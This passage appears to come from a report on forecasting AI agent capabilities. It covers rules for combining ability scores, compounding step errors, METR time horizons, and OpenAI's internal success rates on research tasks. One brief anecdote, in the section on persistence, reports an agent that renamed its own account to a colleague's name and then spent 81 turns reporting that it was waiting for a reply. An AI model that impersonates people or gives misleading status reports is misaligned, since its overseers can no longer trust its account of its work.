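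Parts help less when their forecasts go wrong in the same direction. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error *e*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, their average has a typical error of

e × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose a direct forecast of an overall score is typically wrong by 6 points, and forecasts of its five equally weighted parts are each typically wrong by 10. If the errors in the five forecasts are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the five is typically wrong by 4.5 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 7.7 points, and the direct forecast is better. Errors for AI abilities are probably correlated, because a change in computing budgets or training methods tends to affect many abilities at once.

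Separate scores also don't protect a forecast from sudden changes any better than one overall score does. Hendry and Hubrich found that shifts in the underlying relationships at the time of the forecast affect the accuracy of all the methods but don't change which is more accurate. Inflation is also easier to forecast from its parts than agent capability is, because statisticians know how much each price counts towards the total, while nobody has such weights for the abilities an agent needs to finish a repair.

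### Abilities that vary together may not keep growing together

A strong common factor describes how models differ from one another. A forecaster needs to know how abilities will change over time, which can follow a different pattern. In this example, two models come from 2023 and two from 2026.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| B, 2023 | 30% | 20% |
| C, 2026 | 80% | 90% |
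| D, 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between coding and mathematics scores is 0.95, but within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics. The high overall correlation comes entirely from three years of progress in both. Epoch AI warns about this effect and thinks it partly explains why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, correlate so well with other tests.

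Models released in the same month can also share a common factor that is of little use for predicting future growth. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so abilities will rise together across a mix of small and large models. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in their scores to model size. If companies improve coding through extra training without making their models larger, coding can rise while other abilities stay the same.

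Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the uneven profile of the Claude models as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

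If different abilities improve together because they share an underlying cause, one overall trend would be enough for most purposes. If they improve together only because developers invest in all of them, the overall score is reliable only while that investment continues. An ability that developers stop investing in could fall behind without much effect on the overall score.

Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. A forecaster can also compare changes in scores between successive models from the same company. If releases with unusually large gains in coding also have unusually large gains in reconciling information, the two abilities are more likely to share a cause. If the sizes of the gains are unrelated,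 the forecaster should keep separate trends, even when the scores are highly correlated.

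## How do separate abilities combine into success at a whole task?

A forecaster who extrapolates a separate trend for each ability must then combine the predicted scores into one probability that an agent completes the task. The rule for combining them can matter more than the trends, because the same scores may be compatible with a success rate of 40% or 70%. Which rate is correct depends on whether one ability can make up for another, how often different failures occur in the same run, and what the agent does after a mistake.

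### Average, product and minimum

If an agent's success rates on *n* abilities are p₁ to pₙ, the simplest rules are

weighted sum = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ (the weights *w* add up to 1)

product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

minimum = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

In a weighted sum, a strong ability offsets a weak one. With equal weights, an agent with success rates of 100%, 100% and 0% on three abilities gets 67%. Multiplying the rates gives 0%. Multiplication is the right rule when the task needs every ability and failures are independent. If the rule is to take the minimum, the result equals the lowest rate, and improving any other ability doesn't change it.

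Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at using tools, 90% at keeping to its goal and 60% at reconciling conflicting information. The table shows the effect of different improvements, using an average that weights the three abilities equally.

| Improvement | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 49% | 60% |
| Both strong abilities rise to 99% | 86% | 59% | 60% |
| The weak ability rises to 70% | 83% | 57% | 70% |
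| The weak ability rises to 75% | 85% | 61% | 75% |
| The weak ability rises to 90% | 90% | 73% | 90% |

All three rules give a higher score when the weak ability rises to 90% than when the strong abilities improve, but they differ for smaller gains. If the weak ability rises only to 75%, the average is slightly lower than if the strong abilities had improved, while the product is slightly higher. At 70%, the product is lower too, and only the minimum is higher. If the task needs all three abilities, a forecaster who averages will therefore expect too much from a release that improves what agents already do well.

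Psychologists call a rule compensatory if one skill can offset another, and non-compensatory if it can't. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) describes both kinds of item response model. The compensatory model adds the skills together inside one logistic curve:

P(success) = logistic(a₁ × skill₁ + a₂ × skill₂ + … + b)

A non-compensatory model usually gives each skill its own logistic curve and multiplies the results. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) extends this kind of model to skills that change over time. A forecaster of agents needs something similar, although this model describes people taking exams.

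*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) warns that a simple average can overstate general competence when a basic faculty is weak. But multiplying everything can be just as wrong. An agent repairing a faulty date export might know the correct date format or look it up in the documentation. If either is enough and failures are independent,

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

so rates of 60% and 70% give 88%, which is better than either alone. A realistic rule for the whole repair would combine such alternatives with abilities that have no substitute. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) leaves this decision to the researcher, who adds abilities that can compensate for each other and multiplies those that can't.

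### Component rates leave a wide range

Even when a task clearly needs every ability, its success rate depends on how often the abilities fail in the same run, as well as on their separate success rates. Suppose a task needs three abilities that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. In 100 runs, they fail 10, 20 and 30 times. If no two failures happen in the same run, 60 runs fail and whole-task success is 40%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all happen within the same 30 runs and success is 70%. If the failures are independent, success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

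The same reasoning works for any number of abilities. The share of failed runs can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, and can't be smaller than the largest of them, so

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ whole-task success ≤ smallest p

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The range widens quickly as the list of abilities grows. Ten abilities that each succeed 90% of the time allow anything from 0% to 90%, and independence gives 35%.

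Failures probably overlap more than they would if they were independent, because a hard task tends to be difficult for several abilities at once. Suppose three abilities each succeed 95% of the time on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. Each ability then succeeds 70% of the time overall, and multiplying the three overall rates gives 34%. But the agent finishes 86% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 47%.

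A team can avoid assuming independence by measuring each ability only in runs where the earlier ones worked:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This product is exact for the runs the team observed, no matter how the failures overlap. It is less reliable for future runs, because better agents tend to reach the later stages on harder tasks.

### Small errors over many steps

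An agent also has to use the same abilities repeatedly. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any error makes the whole task fail, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% therefore raises the share of 50-step tasks an agent finishes from 36% to 61%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task an agent completes with probability *s*:

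number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length the agent can handle at the same success rate. A benchmark of single steps would show the improvement from 98% to 99% as a one-point gain, so progress could appear to be ending even though the length of feasible tasks had doubled.

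Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. In his model, an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of work that the task would take a person. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

success = 0.5^(t/h)

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

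Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer number to estimate. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from errors. He did not claim that the rate was precisely constant or that the result would hold beyond METR's tasks. Some existing evidence conflicted with a constant rate, which implies that 80% horizons are 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found them four to six times shorter.

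### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate as his best guess. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which can be written as

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is the constant-rate model when *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the difference for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

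| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The curves agree at the horizon but differ widely at the reliability that much real work requires. Ord reports that another curve, METR's, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's does, and that the data can't show which is right.

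The curve can fall even if an agent's risk of failure stays constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It finishes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The second hour therefore looks much safer than the first. Ord noted this possibility in 2025.

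*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success rate against task length, like METR's, cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task, however precisely the curve is measured. It can rule out a constant risk within every task only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that it nearly always fails.

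After allowing for this, Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model, and some evidence of rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. Zhao also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Testing the same task at several lengths would be more informative.

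### Noticing and repairing errors

The compounding formula changes if an agent can fix its mistakes. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of errors before they do harm,

success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors on 2% of steps in a 50-step task, its chance of success is 36% if it repairs none of them, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine-tenths. Repairing half the errors raises success exactly as much as making half as many. An agent's whole-task success could therefore rise sharply from one release to the next because it repairs more errors, even if its tool use stays the same.

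Measured repair rates can be low. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of multi-turn tool-use tasks, using another model to find the errors. Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. It later repaired about 19% of its faulty steps, and fully repaired about 14% of the runs that contained errors. In the example above, a repair rate of 19% would raise success only from 36% to 44%.

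To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find where it went wrong and correct it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. The stronger model still ended with far fewer errors, about 5% against 25%, and its mistakes may have been harder to fix. But the result is a reason not to assume that recovery improves in step with accuracy.

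When runs fail, agents often seem to have missed errors even though the record contained evidence of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the study left out successful ones, so it can't show how often agents recover.

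Agents recover from mistakes more easily when the environment reports them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, though sometimes very inefficiently. One agent had 468 building sites rejected before it succeeded with seven placement commands. A recovery score from tests with clear error messages may therefore overstate how well agents recover when mistakes go unreported.

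An unrepaired error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A forecaster who assumed that the first step's success rate held at every step, and multiplied accordingly, would have overestimated how well the models without such reasoning did on the whole task.

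*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) goes further and argues that long tasks fail mainly because agents can't see and repair the first error, and less because they err often. In the formula, both matter equally, since success depends on *e* multiplied by (1 − r). Some agents have more room to reduce errors and others to improve repairs, so a team should record the two separately.

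### Why whole-task success can rise suddenly

Because errors compound across steps, steady progress on each step can produce a sudden rise in success on whole tasks. The table shows a case where the error rate per step halves every year and agents don't correct their errors.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 50-step tasks | Success on 500-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 13% | 0% |
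| 2 | 2% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 61% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 88% | 29% |
| 6 | 0.125% | 94% | 54% |

A forecaster who tracked only the 500-step tasks would see a success rate near zero for three years and then a rise to 54% over the next three. The step error rate would show the improvement years earlier. The rise also looks less sudden on a test with tasks of many lengths, such as METR's. In this example, the 50% horizon doubles every year.

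Success at a whole task can also rise suddenly when the last weak ability improves. Suppose a task needs three independent abilities, and two improve from 60% to 95% while the third stays at 5%. Whole-task success goes from 2% to 5%, which is easy to mistake for no progress. If the third ability then reaches 80%, success jumps to 72%. Without the earlier gains, the same improvement would have raised success to only 29%.

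Success at a whole task changes steeply with accuracy per step, which makes component trends useful but also magnifies their errors. If a forecaster expects 99% accuracy per step and the actual figure is 98.5% or 99.5%, success on 50-step tasks will be 47% or 78% instead of 61%. An error of half a point in the component forecast becomes an error of about 15 points in the forecast of whole-task success.

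### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

Few researchers have built a combination rule into a working system. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) did so in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, with a method based on ADeLe's demand levels. They began with 18 abilities of their own, such as planning, working memory and theory of mind (reasoning about what others think and want). They dropped two because the language models used to rate the items gave conflicting ratings for them, and merged the rest into eight dimensions because many tended to appear together. Their test battery had 19,535 items.

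For each ability an item requires, the model calculates a margin, which is the agent's ability minus the item's demand. It then combines the *K* margins with a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln((e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K)

P(success) = logistic(z)

*m* is a margin, *α* is a constant shared by all agents, and *τ* controls how much the weakest ability limits success. The formula gives the average margin when *τ* is close to 0 and the smallest margin when *τ* is very large. Prunty and colleagues set *τ* to 1, which lies between these extremes but gives more weight to the weakest ability.

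Suppose an item requires three abilities, the agent's margins are 3, 3 and −1, and *α* is 0. The predicted chance of success is 84% using the average margin, 27% using the smallest and 52% using the soft minimum. With the soft minimum, raising one of the strong margins by two levels leaves the chance at 52%, but raising the weak one by two levels increases it to 87%. With the average, either change increases it to 91%.

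Prunty and colleagues accept that some abilities compensate for each other and others don't. Careful planning can make up for a poor memory for intentions, but a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the movements. They chose the value of *τ* on statistical grounds, though, by simulating 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checking how well the method recovered those abilities. With simple averaging, the correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.79 on average and 0.61 for the worst dimension. With a *τ* of 1, these rose to 0.84 and 0.76.

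The improvement makes sense. Nearly every item requires some language and factual memory, so an average rarely shows how much either contributes. If the weakest ability mostly determines success, items where language is the weakest give a clear measure of the agent's language ability. But Prunty and colleagues simulated the agents with the same rule they used to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method can recover abilities if tasks work this way. They acknowledge that it gives no evidence that real tasks do, and leave that question to later work.

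To compare agents with real jobs, they asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their work, and used the answers as weights. At this stage they replaced the soft minimum with a weighted geometric mean, which allows more compensation:

suitability = ability₁^w₁ × ability₂^w₂ × … × ability_K^w_K

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of six AI systems for all 18 kinds of work, and it stayed first for 17 of them when the researchers varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses. This is reassuring for someone choosing between the six systems, but the ranking was stable largely because Gemini was strong in most of the abilities that employees valued. The rule for combining abilities could still matter when predicting a success rate.

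Nobody has checked the suitability scores against results on the actual jobs, so their accuracy is unknown. In simulations, the method ranked pairs of agents correctly about 90% of the time. Prunty and colleagues call the real scores comparative and warn against reading them as chances of success, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task required. An agent could score well on the most important ability and still not have enough of it to do the job.

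The battery also tests little long-term planning or interactive tool use, and its scores describe language models without the software that surrounds them in a working agent. That software can supply an ability the model lacks, such as keeping track of objects that are out of view. A minimum rule applied to the model alone would then predict a failure that the complete agent avoids.

### When an ability helps one task and harms another

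All the rules so far assume that improving an ability never makes an agent worse at the whole task. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* points out that abilities can interfere with each other, and gives the example of an agent that is too persistent to be creative.

Suppose an agent has ten attempts at each of two repair tasks. On the first task, each attempt with its initial approach has a 20% chance of working, and no other approach works. The agent succeeds 89% of the time if it keeps that approach for all ten attempts, but only 49% of the time if it switches after three. On the second task, the initial approach never works, and each attempt with the alternative has a 20% chance of working. The agent always fails if it keeps the initial approach, but succeeds 79% of the time if it switches after three attempts.

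A single weight for persistence can't describe both tasks. A forecaster could add an interaction term:

log-odds of success = a + b × persistence + c × flexibility + d × persistence × flexibility

If *d* is positive, persistence helps more when the agent can also change its approach. Five abilities form ten such pairs, each with its own coefficient, which is far too many to estimate from a dozen model releases. It is more practical to fit separate rules for a few kinds of task, or to define the ability so that more of it is usually better.

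*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) defines persistence as continuing after an error, diagnosing it and recovering. In hand-labelled runs on 36 tasks, persistence helped one agent, since 42 of its 96 successes came after it made and repaired an error.

Continued effort can be useless. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. This run would score highly on a measure of continued effort.

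### Coordination may be a separate ability

An agent may have every ability a task requires and still fail to use them together. In *ASIWorld*, agents that could recover from explicit errors had trouble carrying out a chain of dependent stages when nothing prompted them. They also tended to forget small final steps after a long main loop. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate when looking up numbers and adding them were separate tasks than when they had to do both together.

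A team can use the bounds on joint success to check whether its component scores explain whole-task success. If three necessary abilities each succeed 90% of the time, at least one fails in at most 30% of runs, so whole-task success should be at least 70%. If it is only 50%, how the failures overlap can't explain the gap. Either the task needs something the team hasn't measured, such as coordination, or the agent performs worse on the components inside the whole task than in separate tests. A result of 75% would be consistent with the component rates, so it would provide no evidence of a missing ability.

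A team could track coordination by giving agents the same tasks with and without help in organising them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks alone and 70% with a checklist that says when to do each stage. The checklist adds 20 percentage points. If later agents gain less from the same checklist while doing better overall, they are probably getting better at organising the work themselves.

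### Are long projects bundles of shorter tasks?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. This is a reason to expect an agent that can do a week's work to be closer to completing a year-long project than compounding suggests. It makes little sense to split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day is somewhat easier to split, though its parts keep affecting each other. Teams routinely divide a month's work, and nearly always divide projects that take several years of labour.

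Cotra thinks most large software projects resemble many tasks of a few weeks each, so few projects may be year-long tasks in their own right. Cotra allows that a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on software projects of any size. Some would manage and divide the work, others would do the pieces, and all would rely on written records instead of any one agent's memory of the whole.

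Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that isn't in their planning documents. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needed this sense might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people do, so she thinks the approach could work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects.

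When a project is divided into pieces, the chances of failure still compound unless someone catches the failures and has those pieces redone. If a project has 12 necessary pieces and agents complete each with an independent probability of 80%, the whole project succeeds 7% of the time. If a reliable check allows up to three independent attempts at each piece, each piece succeeds 99.2% of the time and the project succeeds 91% of the time. But the repeated runs in METR's data suggest that agents often fail the same task every time. If every failure came from a piece that agents can never do, retries wouldn't help and the project would still succeed only 7% of the time.

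The argument also affects how forecasters should measure task length. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may reflect a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs. The two are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, a range that covered METR's tasks at the time, but a large project might take one person two years and a large team only three weeks. If team time is the better measure, horizons measured in one person's working time could soon start to grow faster than exponentially, in which case a forecaster who extended the old trend would predict success on large projects too late.

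## What have tests of real agents shown about parts and wholes?

An agent that scores well on separate abilities may still do badly at whole tasks because it fails to combine them, because it lacks an ability that nobody scored, or because its work differs from the tests. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns the last of these explanations. There is much less evidence about how well agents combine abilities, because few studies score the parts and the whole on the same tasks.

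### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. The company's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long a person would have needed.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

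Both the success rates and the working times are OpenAI's own estimates from internal measurements, so outsiders largely have to trust them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI's method counts some of that work as successful, the true success rates are lower.

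The improvement is still large. The odds of success nearly tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Success also fell less with length than Ord's constant-risk model predicts. Under that model, October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks implies about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. This is likely because agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, so they would have failed many of the long tasks they failed even at half the length.

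Part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate rather than from more capable agents. OpenAI warned that such a change may have happened, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. If staff delegated only these two kinds of task, the same agents would succeed at 36% of tasks overall if monitoring made up a fifth of them, and at 52% if it made up half.

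People may also hand over harder work once they trust an agent, and the success rate would then understate progress. OpenAI could reduce the problem by weighting each kind of task by its share in March, or by giving the March model a sample of October's tasks.

The agents also used far more computing time. Between May and October, the average researcher went from running about 4 hours of agent work a day to about 46, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. If some of that extra time went into longer or repeated attempts at the same task, success would have risen through better elicitation as well as better models. Anyone extending the trend would then be assuming that spending will keep growing too. The median researcher's spending rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's customer prices, and it can't grow by 60% a month for long.

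### Uneven results by kind of work

The rates differ widely between kinds of research work. Two of the figures below come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
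| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These results don't show whether agents have the parts of research but can't put them together, because each row covers whole tasks of one kind. Agents may do badly at serving code because they are very weak at one ability it needs or slightly weak at several, and the success rates fit either explanation. To find out which is right, OpenAI would have to score the transcripts by ability.

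The rates do show why success on tasks of a few hours doesn't translate directly into success on projects. Suppose a small project requires building one test environment, launching one training run and monitoring it. Agents with these rates would complete the project 8% of the time if failures were independent, 29% if failures overlapped as much as possible, and never if they overlapped as little as possible. The average of the three rates, 48%, is higher than the project's success rate could be, because the project needs all three pieces.

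People currently fill these gaps. Infobae reports that in an informal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails at most serving tasks can therefore still be very useful to someone who knows when to step in, so a forecast of how well agents will do unaided shouldn't be treated as a forecast of how useful they will be.

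People also still choose most of the ideas. Researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher who works on the first stage of training said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had supplied key insights for the newer model, and another said that his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff said that agents lack "research taste". The success rates don't measure this, because a person decides that a task is worth doing before an agent receives it.

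### Tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on some tasks that require this judgement and found them weaker on those than on checkable tasks.

The test-design task is the more informative of the two judgement tasks that Newsroom America describes. No model has produced a useful design, but METR's staff rated designs from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A graded rating can therefore show progress that a yes-or-no result misses, as a step score can for a long task. But forecasters can't use these ratings to predict when a model will first produce a useful design, because nobody knows how far above the bar a design has to be before METR's researchers would want to use it.

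Designing a test is a whole task that requires knowing what earlier tests covered, writing working code and judging which question is worth asking. METR's other judgement task, in which models rated philosophical arguments, is closer to a component test because it requires little besides judgement. Models also did worse than people on that task. Weak judgement is therefore a plausible explanation for the poor test designs, even if models have no special difficulty combining abilities. However, rating philosophical arguments is only loosely related to choosing a good AI test.

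The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check. Human ratings are slow to collect and may drift as raters get used to better work, so a forecaster would want the same people to rate old and new designs together without knowing which model made them.

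### How far do test horizons exceed real work?

METR itself has listed ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes several in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores every METR task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that tasks at work are often tied to other tasks, goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well.

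In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam tried to quantify the difference by comparing the 80% time horizon that benchmarks predict with the one he derived from figures on the companies' internal work. Google had published a chart like OpenAI's, but for only one period. The last column below is the product of his first two numbers, which gives the benchmark horizon he must have used.

| Company | 80% horizon at work | Naam's ratio | Implied benchmark horizon |
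|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |

Naam estimated these benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI. METR did not measure them, and the longest 80% horizon he reports from METR is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. To go past that, he extended a rule of thumb from METR's data, in which about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If he had used four hours for both companies, the ratios would have been 15 and 27. That is still a big gap, but about half of the OpenAI ratio depends on the extended rule.

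Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates are for their own specialists, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this but notes that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Even so, a full tenfold correction would reduce them to factors of about 3 and 4. The true correction is probably smaller, since ten is the upper estimate.

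Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on solvable tasks. If a tenth of its tasks are too ambiguous to solve, it has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon falls to half an hour. Its 50% horizon falls only to 3.2 hours. If a quarter of the tasks are unsolvable, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unsolvable tasks and broken tools, so the result depends on how well he guessed their share.

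Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more to a forecaster, because a constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would suggest. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows horizons from two logistic curves, one fitted to the two success rates for March and the other to the two for October. Both fits place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

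| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, real work seems to lag far behind the benchmarks, as Naam says. At 50%, the horizon for real work doubles nearly as fast as METR's, which doubles about every four months. Both results come from the same four percentages, but the 80% horizon is less reliable because it lies far below the two-hour tasks where the data begin. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the estimated 80% horizon would rise to 24 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. Naam's estimate rests on a fuller monthly series than this check does. But a forecaster should be wary of any claim about the growth of real-world horizons that holds at only one success level.

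Equal ratios of time also don't mean equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using curves that could bend. Difficulty for AI barely rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam's horizons of 9 and 16 minutes fall inside the flat range. If company tasks follow the same pattern, the present gap in ability is smaller than the ratios suggest, and a small improvement could take both horizons to 30 minutes and cut the ratios to about 12 and 18.

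Benchmark horizons can also be too low for some work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, whose author works at METR, describes agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler, or ported a very large game to a new platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured horizons suggested. The jobs were very well specified, so an agent may have a horizon of weeks for writing a compiler but minutes for the mix of requests a researcher types in a day.

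Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of ordinary work an agent can take over, but much weaker evidence for any particular ratio between the two. It also doesn't show that agents fail to combine their abilities, because METR's horizon already measures success on whole tasks. The agents combined their abilities well enough to finish those tasks, and the ordinary work was a different kind of task.

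### Knowledge and reasoning in scientific agents

To show how well an agent combines the parts of a task, a study has to test it on the parts as well as the whole. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps, but the lower success rates on longer tasks were indirect evidence for this.

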